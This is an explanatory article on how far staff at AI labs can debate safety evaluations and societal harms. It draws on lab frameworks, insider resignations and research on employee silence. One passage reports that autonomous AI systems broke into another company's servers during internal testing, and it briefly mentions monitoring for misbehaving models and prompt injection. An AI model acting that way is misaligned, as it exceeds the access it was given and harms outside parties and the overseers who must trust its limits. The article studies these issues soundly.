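# Open debate about safety inside AI labs: what lets researchers argue over safety evaluations and societal harms

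## What counts as open debate about safety inside an AI lab?

An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Employees of these labs test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers, and they are often the first to see signs that a product already on sale is harming its users. Outsiders see less of this evidence and see it later, so finding and fixing problems early depends heavily on whether an employee who thinks a test is weak or a product is harmful can tell someone with the power to act, and on what that person must then do.

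Debate about safety is open when staff can start it without permission, take part without being penalized for it, and still change what the lab does. It does not have to be public. Much of the material is confidential, some of it for good reason, since a detailed account of how a model helps someone work with a pathogen is itself dangerous. Twenty people with the right access can have an open debate in private. A company-wide meeting full of frank questions doesn't qualify if the executives have already made up their minds.

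In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) listed suppressing internal concerns as one way an AI developer could cause a catastrophic accident. They argued by analogy with Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the Challenger space shuttle, which makes the claim plausible but doesn't show how often AI labs suppress concerns.

### What a lab decides, and who takes part

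A lab decides whether to start or continue training a model, whether to let its employees use it, and whether to release it or hold it back. Danger can start before release, though release gets most of the attention. During internal testing in July 2026, autonomous OpenAI systems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, which is training by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI divided a model's life into research in sealed environments, use by employees and use by outsiders, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more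 time to meet its own safety standards.

Several groups take part in such decisions. Model builders design and train the system. Safety teams test it and build safeguards. OpenAI (2025), for example, listed a preparedness team for catastrophic risks, research teams for safety and alignment (making models behave as people intend), and platform safety teams that watch how customers use the products. Societal-impact teams, where a lab has them, study effects on jobs, politics or users' wellbeing. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) drew on a Financial Times report that OpenAI had spread the preparedness team's work across existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said separate leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. Such changes matter to an employee with a doubt because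 she needs to know whose job it is to hear it.

Safety evaluations, safety frameworks and system cards come up constantly. A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous, and a lab uses it to decide on training, internal use or release. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the same purpose, with tests running throughout training and deployment. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic (2026) calls its own framework voluntary, though GovAI points out that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on such policies. A system card is a report on a model's tests and safeguards,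 which the lab publishes with the model, after it has decided to launch.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how these pieces fit together. Before a release, staff run automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have become dangerous. They put the scores into a Capabilities Report, along with any context needed to interpret them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" with human experts or outside testers. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews a report on safeguards. It then makes a recommendation to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. A committee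 of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

So the advisory group can only advise. OpenAI's leadership appoints its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and leaders may decide without the group, which in the framework's wording cannot "filibuster". One argument for this is that someone has to decide, and if the group could block a launch by talking, any determined minority would have a veto. But it also means an objection can pass through every level of review without changing the decision. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but the process it described in November still includes both the advisory group and the board committee.

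OpenAI has recently agreed to work with four third-party assessors, outside organisations with access to test a lab's models or check its safety claims. They are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not already approved, although assessors may request additional names.

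### Voice, psychological safety, culture, climate and blame

Organisational researchers have several terms for speaking up at work, which people often use interchangeably. A hypothetical incident can show how they differ. A tester discovers that her own script has been scoring a model's dangerous answers as failures.

*Employee voice* is an employee's decision to raise a concern or an idea with someone who could act on it. The tester exercises voice if she writes to the head of testing, but not if she grumbles to a friend in another department who can do nothing about it. *Psychological safety* is a team's shared belief that members can speak up, ask questions or admit errors without being punished or humiliated. A stubborn person may speak up in a team without psychological safety, and a team that has it may still say nothing because everyone assumes somebody else has already reported the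 fault.

An organisation's *safety culture* is the shared values and habits that determine how much weight it gives safety when safety conflicts with other aims. Correcting the script means rerunning the tests and launching a week late, and the culture shows in whether managers accept the delay as normal or try to avoid it. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general alleged an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", ITPro reported. No court has yet assessed the allegation.

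*Safety climate* is how much priority staff say, in surveys, their workplace actually gives to safety. For example, a survey might find that 80% of the tester's colleagues agree that their managers would delay a product for safety, though the colleagues could be wrong. *Just culture* is a rule that people are punished for reckless conduct but not for honest mistakes or good-faith reporting. Under this rule, the tester can report her own faulty script without losing her standing, but a colleague who knew about the fault and deleted the logs would lose theirs.

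### Targeted debate and its neighbours

*Targeted debate* is argument about one specific result, harm or decision while the decision can still change. For example, researchers might argue about whether a test gave the model enough attempts, and whether to launch on Thursday before they know.

General talk about AI risk differs from debate about a particular launch because it doesn't require anyone to change a launch plan. Staff and executives may argue in a lab's chat channels over whether AI will end civilisation while every launch goes ahead as planned. That is partly why such talk is easy to allow, and why a lab's reputation for candour on large questions is poor evidence of candour about its next launch.

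Public warnings by former employees can be accurate and can influence legislators. But former employees have usually lost access to the data, so they can no longer check their claims, and the lab has often already made the decision that prompted the warning.

Someone who files a formal complaint alleges that somebody broke a rule and asks for an investigation. Anthropic (2026) has a policy for reporting breaches of its safety framework, which includes protection against retaliation, meaning punishment for raising a concern. An evaluator who thinks a colleague chose a poor method may not be accusing anyone of a breach, but if she can only raise the issue through a complaint, she has to turn a scientific disagreement into a charge against a teammate. Anthropic's February 2026 revision added a way to make informal inquiries about possible violations. This makes it easier to come forward, but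 the employee is still asking whether someone violated the policy.

### An illustration: three days before launch

In this invented case, an evaluator works at a lab with a decision chain like OpenAI's. On Monday, three days before a launch, she rereads the results of a test of whether the new model can break into computer systems. The model succeeded in 5% of attempts, and the advisory group has already concluded that it is below the indicative threshold of 20%. She notices that the test allowed only one attempt per task, but a real attacker could keep trying. If each attempt at a task has an independent 5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in twenty attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

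Her colleagues can reasonably reply that attempts are rarely independent. A model that fails a task because it lacks some piece of knowledge will probably fail it all twenty times. The 5% may come from a few easy tasks that the model solves every time, and then the extra attempts would add almost nothing. Neither she nor her colleagues can settle this by argument alone.

A problem similar to her worry has occurred in practice. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. These included best-of-N, which lets a model try several times and keeps the best answer, and chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason in steps. The company judged the risk that the evaluations had greatly understated a model's ability to be low. OpenAI treats the result of any one-off test as a lower bound on what a model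 can do. The evaluator's point is therefore reasonable. Whether it has any effect by Thursday depends on access to the data, time, a named person who must answer, and freedom from penalty.

She needs the records of individual attempts and the score for each task, because the dispute depends on whether the successes cluster. She probably has them as a member of the test team, but a colleague elsewhere in the company might not. At OpenAI, any employee may request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. A summary that gave only "5%, below threshold" would hide the flaw.

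Time to rerun an evaluation is harder to secure. Twenty attempts per task take roughly twenty times the computing of one, and then somebody has to read the output. If the new run finishes after the planned launch date, the company must either delay the launch or let the objection lapse. OpenAI's advisory group can ask for a deep dive, and it has a fast track for urgent changes in the company's understanding of a model's safety. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose that developers model the risks and set thresholds before the final training run, so that only measurement and an open-ended search for new risks remain near the launch.

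The default when nobody settles the question also matters. OpenAI expects staff to pause a model's activity when the company's monitoring raises a top-priority alert about it and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The invented lab, by contrast, will release its model on Thursday unless someone intervenes.

A named person must also give her an answer, with reasons, before the launch. Campos and colleagues propose a "risk owner" responsible for each risk, plus an audit function that is insulated from peer pressure and can challenge decisions. OpenAI records the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, which helps, but its framework doesn't require anyone to reply to the person who objected. The answer can be no, as in "We looked at the task scores, the successes come from four easy tasks, and we are going ahead", but an acknowledgement such as "Thanks, we'll bear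 it in mind" doesn't count.

Open debate requires that researchers can raise safety concerns without being penalized, and outsiders will find this condition the hardest to check. A lab could fire a researcher who questions a test result three days before a launch, but her manager might also penalize her less visibly, by leaving her off the next launch or describing her as not very pragmatic when promotions come up. The most revealing case is one where the lab delays the launch, runs the test again and finds that she was wrong. If her manager penalizes her for the delay, her colleagues will learn to speak only when they are certain. Since hardly anyone is certain that close to a launch, most of them will keep their concerns to themselves.

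None of this gives her a veto. A debate can be open even if she has all four and loses the argument, but a lab where objectors lose every time should make an observer suspicious.

### The same lab, with a harm and no agreed test

In another hypothetical case, a researcher on the societal-impact team suspects that the model's warm manner leads some lonely users to withdraw from other people. This would be a societal harm, meaning damage to people or institutions from ordinary use of a product. She has forty conversations that worry her and a pattern in the usage figures, but no threshold to cite and no test whose results her colleagues have agreed to accept.

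A safety framework may offer little support to a researcher worried about people's growing dependence on a chatbot. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers risks of "severe harm", which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI fully tracks such a risk only if it is also plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Dependence on a chatbot grows slowly and is hard to measure. OpenAI used these criteria to leave persuasion out of the framework in 2025, and dealt with it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote later to meet legal requirements, does include harmful manipulation, but the company calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may suit such risks better than testing before release.

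That view is scientifically reasonable, since a week of laboratory tests is unlikely to reveal what a year of use does to someone. But it also removes the launch deadline that made the evaluator's objection urgent, so nobody has to answer.

The researcher's other conditions also differ from the evaluator's. Her data are private conversations, which the lab has good reason to guard even from its own staff. She needs months rather than the days the evaluator needed, and people keep using the product in the meantime. The person best placed to act may be the head of the product, whose results depend on how much people use it. The researcher also has no equivalent of rerunning the test, which could have shown that the evaluator was right, so colleagues can more easily mistake her concern for a matter of taste or politics.

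Her most useful first request is probably for the lab to name someone who will agree with her in writing on what finding would lead to a product change and by what date they will look at it. That would give the two of them a decision to argue about.

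## What do current and former staff say about it?

Outsiders usually have to rely on people who were there to learn how an argument over a launch went. Since 2024, many current and former AI lab staff have talked publicly about how their employers treat safety. Their accounts bear on whether staff could raise a concern, whether anyone with power took it up, and whether the lab then did anything differently. These questions are easy to confuse, because an employee who resigns after two years of arguing without changing anything can sound much like one whose employer told her to keep quiet. But the remedies differ, since protection from retaliation does little for a researcher who already speaks freely to the chief executive but can't change the lab's decisions.

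In several of the best-known accounts, staff could speak freely but changed little by doing so. Fewer accounts describe staff being silenced, and those mostly concern publishing research or criticising the company after leaving it.

### Could people speak?

Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI for more than six years, led its policy research, and finished as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. In that role he advised the executives and the board on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. When he left in October 2024, he gave his reasons in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*. He wrote that he had already told the executives and the board "a fair amount" about what OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that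 he didn't think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial.

Brundage could speak bluntly to the board but felt restricted in what he could publish. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication rules and thought some limits reasonable in a company, but he felt they had "become too much". Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI in 2025, complained more sharply about publication, and eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* discussed his case alongside Brundage's. In his farewell, Brundage also urged colleagues to raise concerns inside the company and warned that OpenAI would decide badly "if we succumb to groupthink", according to Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues*. He probably didn't expect managers to punish anyone who took that advice, but the warning suggests he thought people were agreeing too easily.

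Jacob Coxon's resignation in early September 2026 gave outsiders an unusual view of what staff were telling each other. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reported Coxon's charge that neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon wrote that OpenAI staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as careful.

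His colleagues seem to have been unsurprised. "It’s what we’ve all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, according to a New York Times report that The Irish Times republished. Another wrote approvingly that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". A dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google told the reporters about conversations in office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Some people were apparently comfortable arguing in office channels, where their employer could read it. Others may have used encrypted chats because they weren't, or because they wanted to talk to people at rival companies and couldn't easily use either company's system.

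Some current employees then said much the same under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind said he was worried that AI would kill everyone. Hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, had publicly asked whether things were moving too fast, according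 to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

These statements would be hard to explain if the labs simply forbade criticism, but they are weaker evidence that an ordinary evaluator can challenge a launch. Hubinger, Marks and Clark hold senior posts, and a company may tolerate criticism from them that it would not tolerate from a first-year employee. Most of what they said was also about AI in general. At Anthropic, a warning that AI might kill everyone is not far from the company's own position. Days after Coxon's post, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay saying that labs must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is stronger evidence, because it criticises his employer's work in the area he leads.

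Some staff have also said directly that labs discouraged people from speaking. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, a group of OpenAI whistleblowers accused the company in June 2024 of using "hardball tactics", including restrictive exit contracts, to stop workers voicing concerns. OpenAI also dismissed three researchers in autumn 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, told The New York Times that for a long time people kept quiet in public because they feared looking too alarmist or extreme. Leahy campaigns from outside the labs, so his account is secondhand, but if he is right, researchers held back without being asked to by managers.

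### Did anyone with power listen?

An employee has been heard if someone with power gave her a reasoned answer, even if the answer was no. Complaints about not being heard are hard to judge from outside, because people who lose an argument often feel that nobody listened.

Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 shows that a researcher can argue with leadership about safety and still think it gets too little weight. Leike was head of alignment and, with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Few researchers had more direct access to a company's leadership. On leaving, he wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said he had been disagreeing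 with OpenAI's leadership, according to Fortune (2025). He would have had the same complaint whether executives ignored his arguments or considered them carefully and still ranked a product launch higher.

Others on the safety staff left in the following months. By late August 2024, Fortune (2024) had named eight more, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. The number of departures in such a short time fits Leike's description, but people also leave because a friend has left or another lab offers them a better job, and a list of names doesn't show why each person left.

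Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who left OpenAI later in 2024, found that its teams were increasingly cut off from one another and that it was getting harder to shape the direction of the technology. Constant reorganisations at some labs made this worse, she said in a Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post ran as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. An evaluator may know that a test is weak while the person planning the launch, in another department, does not. If they used to work together, she can mention it to him in passing. After a reorganisation, she may have to find out who he is and persuade her new manager that the problem is worth raising.

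Such links can be lost quickly, as Brundage's own team shows. When he left, OpenAI moved the team's economists under its chief economist and distributed everyone else among other teams. It later dispersed its preparedness staff in a similar way. There is a reasonable case for this, since a safety researcher who works alongside the people building a product may hear of problems sooner and have more say than one in a separate department. But she also loses the colleagues who shared her concerns, and perhaps a manager whose job was to pass them on to leadership.

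The most detailed recent account comes from David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026 after about three and a half years. He had helped draft the *Preparedness Framework* and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", he argued that the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. He especially objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. As quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he said that a culture of extremely confident people starts from "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

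According to the summary in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson felt that he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change in the company's thinking, but the pace of work made this next to impossible. On this account, lack of time was enough to prevent the argument, without anyone refusing to hear him. Senior people need weeks to debate whether the whole approach is sound, and a company that is always preparing its next launch never has those weeks. The evaluator in the invented case, three days from release, also ran short of time, though she needed only a rerun of one test.

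Robinson was well placed to see how OpenAI handles safety. Matias (2026), who knows him personally, called him one of the most pragmatic people he knew and saw his decision to give up on reform from within as a warning in itself. But a friend's praise can't confirm what happened inside OpenAI. Robinson worked mainly on the system cards, which come at the end of the process. Writing twelve of them would show him how rushed each launch was, but might show him less about how the Safety Advisory Group had weighed a particular objection the week before.

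Calvin French-Owen gave a more favorable account of OpenAI. He was an engineer there from May 2024 to June 2025 and took part in the seven-week sprint that produced its Codex coding assistant, according to Shibu (2025), in *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI*. In *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), he said he did not leave because of any personal drama. He wrote that safety was a bigger part of OpenAI's work than its online critics might lead readers to think. He saw many people working on it, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm, political manipulation, help with biological weapons, and prompt injection, in which hidden text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Fewer worked on theoretical risks such as a model seeking power. He said most of the safety work was unpublished and that OpenAI should release more of it.

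French-Owen and Leike could both be right. A company might hire hundreds of people to stop its chatbot from giving harmful answers and still neglect the longer-term research that Leike's team did. French-Owen's account is good evidence that safety work had people and attention, and that more than a few embattled researchers cared about it. But it includes little about what happened when one of those people wanted to delay a launch, an argument he might never have seen as a product engineer.

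Some prominent resignations are weaker evidence about internal debate than their publicity suggests. Steven Adler, a safety researcher at OpenAI, publicly announced his departure in January 2025 and called the labs' race towards AGI a risky gamble. That was a judgement about the whole industry, and it could be correct even if debate inside OpenAI was open. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, published a letter in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quoted a passage in which he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Tech Brew (2026) quoted his mention of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most".

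Sharma did not say what he had set aside or who had pressed him to. He may have raised specific objections and lost, or felt a general strain that he never expressed as an objection. He planned to withdraw and study poetry, so it is hard to accuse him of promoting himself to a new employer. Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI the same week, gave a more specific reason that readers could examine, the company's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT.

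The September 2026 Reuters story also covered frominside.ai, which has video testimonies that Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, collected from current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment research engineer still at OpenAI, said the labs were racing one another "kind of blindfolded". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that figure "ridiculously high". Participants also said that labs celebrated people who build new models more than those who urge caution. If so, researchers who raise concerns might get a polite hearing but still see their colleagues' careers advance faster than their own.

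The report that comes closest to describing targeted debate is *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which Axios published on 24 November 2026. It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said many employees no longer believed that the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be safely released to the public. People at both companies were arguing about whether to keep such models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Staff with direct knowledge told Mills they feared that executives would put profit first, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. By this account, employees were debating the right subject at the right time but doubted that the decision-makers were part of that debate.

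An Anthropic spokesperson addressed the substance in a reply to Axios, saying that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" because the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. That is a serious objection to keeping models internal, one of the options under discussion, and any employee who favours that option ought to have an answer. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

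### Did anything change?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they act on safety concerns, and both can point to examples. Responding to Robinson's essay, OpenAI said it pauses training or holds models back "when we need to slow down", Financial Express reported. It has done each at least once, interrupting reinforcement learning after its systems broke into Hugging Face and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch misbehaving models earlier in training. Anthropic told Axios it had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security.

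It is less clear how much of this was due to staff. Nolan attributed the training pauses partly to growing concern among employees, more than 1,300 of whom had signed a letter in July 2026 asking for tools to slow automated AI development. But OpenAI's systems had just attacked another company, and its executives would have been under pressure to stop and investigate even if no employee had spoken up. A bad test result could likewise have led to the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra without anyone objecting. Better evidence of staff influence would be a case where the results looked acceptable, someone challenged them, and the lab changed its plan before anything went wrong.

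In the week after Coxon resigned, employees urged top executives to pause development, six people told The New York Times. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a staff meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside rival labs, according to two people who attended. Amodei's essay appeared that Saturday, and Altman quickly agreed with it. Within days, the leaders had publicly endorsed a version of what employees had asked for, which suggests that employees had some influence. But the executives had other reasons to endorse it, including interest from Congress and alarm over the Hugging Face attack.

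Altman's version was also conditional on other labs slowing down. Executives had practical reasons for this condition. Two people with knowledge of the matter said the companies feared that an agreement to slow down could break competition law, and Chinese developers might overtake American ones that stopped. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and is now chief scientist of the non-profit Resolution, told Reuters that the labs were exaggerating how much this was purely a coordination problem. He said that by pacing themselves they seemed to mean "don’t speed up a lot".

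The companies' schedules give Irving some support. In the week of Coxon's resignation, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model at the time. Both companies released new models in September. Their leaders might reply that they had heard the case for stopping and rejected it, because a careful lab that stops alone gives the lead to a careless one. That would be a reasoned answer to whether the industry should slow down, but it wouldn't answer an employee who says a particular test was inadequate, since her lab could rerun the test whatever its competitors do.

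OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is the clearest known case of an insider's doubts leading people with formal power to act. Sutskever told three board members that he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI", according to a 2025 Atlantic article that Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarised. The board had also discovered that Altman had not been forthcoming with it on several matters, including a breach of the Deployment Safety Board's protocols for reviewing releases. The board removed Altman, but he returned as chief executive five days later, after pressure from employees and investors. Sutskever left the company the following May.

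The board heard a concern and acted on it, but its decision was reversed in less than a week, partly because of staff pressure. Many employees wanted Altman back, although accounts by departing safety researchers can give the impression that employees want caution and executives want speed. A lab that gave its staff more say over launches would not necessarily launch more slowly.

### Whose accounts reach the public?

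Public resignations can show that a kind of failure happens but not how often, because people who leave in protest select themselves. When a manager fixes a weak test because an evaluator complained, the evaluator has no reason to resign and probably couldn't publish the details anyway. Suppose that staff at each of two labs raise 200 concerns in a year, and managers deal properly with 190 of them at one lab but only 20 at the other. If ten disappointed people leave each lab and write about it, a newspaper reader will see ten accounts from each.

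Former staff may also have something to gain. Several now work for non-profits that study or campaign about AI, and public worry helps such organisations raise money and find an audience. Palisade gathered the frominside.ai testimonies to bring researchers' worries to the public, so contented employees were unlikely to feature in them. Current staff can be biased in their employer's favour, as Brundage pointed out. He found it hard to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day, and said he left partly to be less biased. Those who stay also have careers and working relationships to protect, so their praise deserves somewhat less weight, and criticism they sign with their own names deserves more.

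Anonymous sources can be franker, but nobody outside the newsroom can check them. Mills's sources were familiar with the internal debates, and some of the people she spoke to worked outside the two companies. Readers can't tell how many of them build or test the models, or whether several were describing the same meeting. OpenAI alone had about 3,000 employees by mid-2025, so two dozen people would be less than 1% of its staff even if they all worked there. They may be the people best placed to know, but "many employees" is their estimate of what colleagues think, and a safety researcher whose friends are mostly safety researchers could easily overestimate the number.

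The accounts resemble one another. In 2024 Leike complained about priorities at OpenAI, and in 2026 Robinson complained about its pace. Coxon thought that people at Anthropic understood the danger and carried on anyway. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had reached their views separately, but many of them know each other and have read each other's posts, and Robinson introduced himself as the latest in "a parade of former colleagues". Hubinger and Nanda both put the chance of extinction at around 10%. These two well-informed people at different companies are clearly very worried, but neither of them measured anything, and critics object that nobody can verify or disprove such claims. Financial Express also misattributed Hubinger's estimate, reporting that Anthropic itself had warned of a chance above 10% when he had offered the figure as his personal opinion.

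Outsiders also know far more about some labs than others. The Atlantic article on OpenAI drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees and executives. Nolan noted that few departing staff had publicly criticized Anthropic before Coxon. Nanda and Kirsch have spoken publicly about AI risk and the race between labs while working at Google DeepMind, but they have said little about how arguments over a Google launch go. There is even less evidence about Meta, only that some of its researchers took part in the conversations that followed Coxon's post. People have also left xAI with warnings, but no account from there is nearly as detailed as Brundage's or Robinson's.

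Staff at a lab may say little because managers resolve their concerns, confidentiality rules frighten them, the lab employs few safety researchers, or reporters take less interest in it, so their quiet doesn't show that they are content. Counting public critics could even rank the labs in the wrong order, since employees are more likely to criticise a company by name when they expect to keep their jobs afterwards.

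## Why do people who see a problem stay silent?

A lab where few people raise concerns may have few problems, or many that nobody reports. Organisational researchers have studied silence in other workplaces for decades, mostly among nurses, office workers and factory teams. They have good evidence that silence is common and that it varies between teams with the same employer. They know less about what causes it in a given case. The cause matters to a lab because an employee who fears for her job needs something different from one who assumes a colleague has already reported the fault.

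### Better-led wards, more reported errors

Amy Edmondson, who studies work teams, expected well-led hospital units to have fewer drug errors, but her 1996 study appeared to show the opposite. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, trained investigators spent six months looking for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals by reading patients' charts, visiting every day and collecting confidential reports. They detected 2.3 errors per thousand patient-days in one unit and 23.7 in another, and they tended to find more where staff rated the nurse manager highly as a coach. The correlation was 0.74, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two rankings match exactly.

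Edmondson thought it more likely that nurses with good managers hid fewer mistakes than that good managers made nurses careless. How the investigators learned of each error gives her some support. Errors they knew about only because someone reported them correlated with coaching at 0.79, while errors that also turned up in the charts correlated at 0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance. Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error showed no relationship with how staff rated the unit. A second researcher, who hadn't seen the error figures, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates apart from one unit. A nurse in the most authoritarian unit recalled that her manager treated her as if she were "on trial" after she harmed a patient.

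The sample was only eight units, though, so the 0.55 correlation between the survey's direct measure of willingness to report and detected errors could easily be luck. Edmondson also acknowledged that she couldn't separate the errors nurses made from the errors somebody detected, so the well-led units may have made either fewer or more mistakes than the others.

If the number of safety concerns raised by employees at an AI lab doubles in a year, the models may have become more dangerous or the staff more willing to speak. A manager whose bonus depends on keeping that number low could reduce it by being unpleasant to employees who raise concerns.

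### Teams where people can ask questions

Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, measured the belief for which the hospital study had given only indirect evidence. She surveyed 427 employees in 51 teams at an American office furniture maker. They rated statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team" and how often their team did things that help it learn, such as seeking feedback, discussing errors and looking for better ways to work. Teams that felt safer reported much more of this behaviour (correlation 0.80).

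That figure is probably inflated because the same people answered both sets of questions, and members of a happy team may rate it highly on everything. Edmondson therefore also asked managers outside each team, who received its work, to rate its learning. Their ratings correlated with the team's psychological safety at 0.60, which is still strong. But these managers barely distinguished between a team's learning and its performance, so their ratings may partly reflect their overall opinion of the team.

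One product development team she interviewed kept going down "blind alleys", perfecting one design at a time before asking anyone outside for a reaction. A member recalled that many colleagues wanted to carry out management's assignment without questioning it because they were worried about "getting their hands slapped". An evaluation team at an AI lab could likewise run the agreed test carefully and never ask whether it was the right one.

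At one company, about two-fifths of the variation in employees' answers about psychological safety came from differences between teams. A lab's average score could therefore be high even if one team, such as its cyber evaluation team, had stopped objecting to anything.

Edmondson studied teams at a single company and didn't choose them to be representative. *Psychological Safety*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, combined results from earlier studies, with 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups. The State of Michigan's plain-language summary of the findings, *Questions about Psychological Safety Answered*, lists supportive colleagues and a clear understanding of one's job among the things that may help people feel safe.

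Personality seems to matter too. Frazier and colleagues cite earlier research in which employees who habitually took the initiative were less likely to see their workplace as unsafe, even when they had reason to. If a head of research asks her most outspoken scientist whether people feel free to disagree, the scientist may sincerely say yes even though everyone else feels differently.

Pooling many correlations gives a more precise estimate, but it doesn't show whether psychological safety leads people to discuss errors or whether people come to feel safe after discussing a few errors without anything bad happening. To find out, researchers would have to choose some managers at random, change how they behave, and see whether their teams then raised more problems. Researchers have run few experiments like that, and most of what they know comes from surveys.

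There is little evidence on why people stay silent in research laboratories. Scientists criticise one another's methods as part of the job, which should make it easier to question a test at an AI lab than a furniture design. But they are also used to demanding evidence, which may make it harder to voice a hunch.

### Fear of punishment

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 people who worked full time in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries while studying part time for an MBA. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. One man at a non-profit, asked about holes in its research process, said that "we generally don't say anything to the directors of the projects". The 85% rate may be too high for workers in general. The researchers recruited volunteers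 from four classes at one university and told them in advance what the study was about, so people who had experienced the problem may have been more likely to take part.

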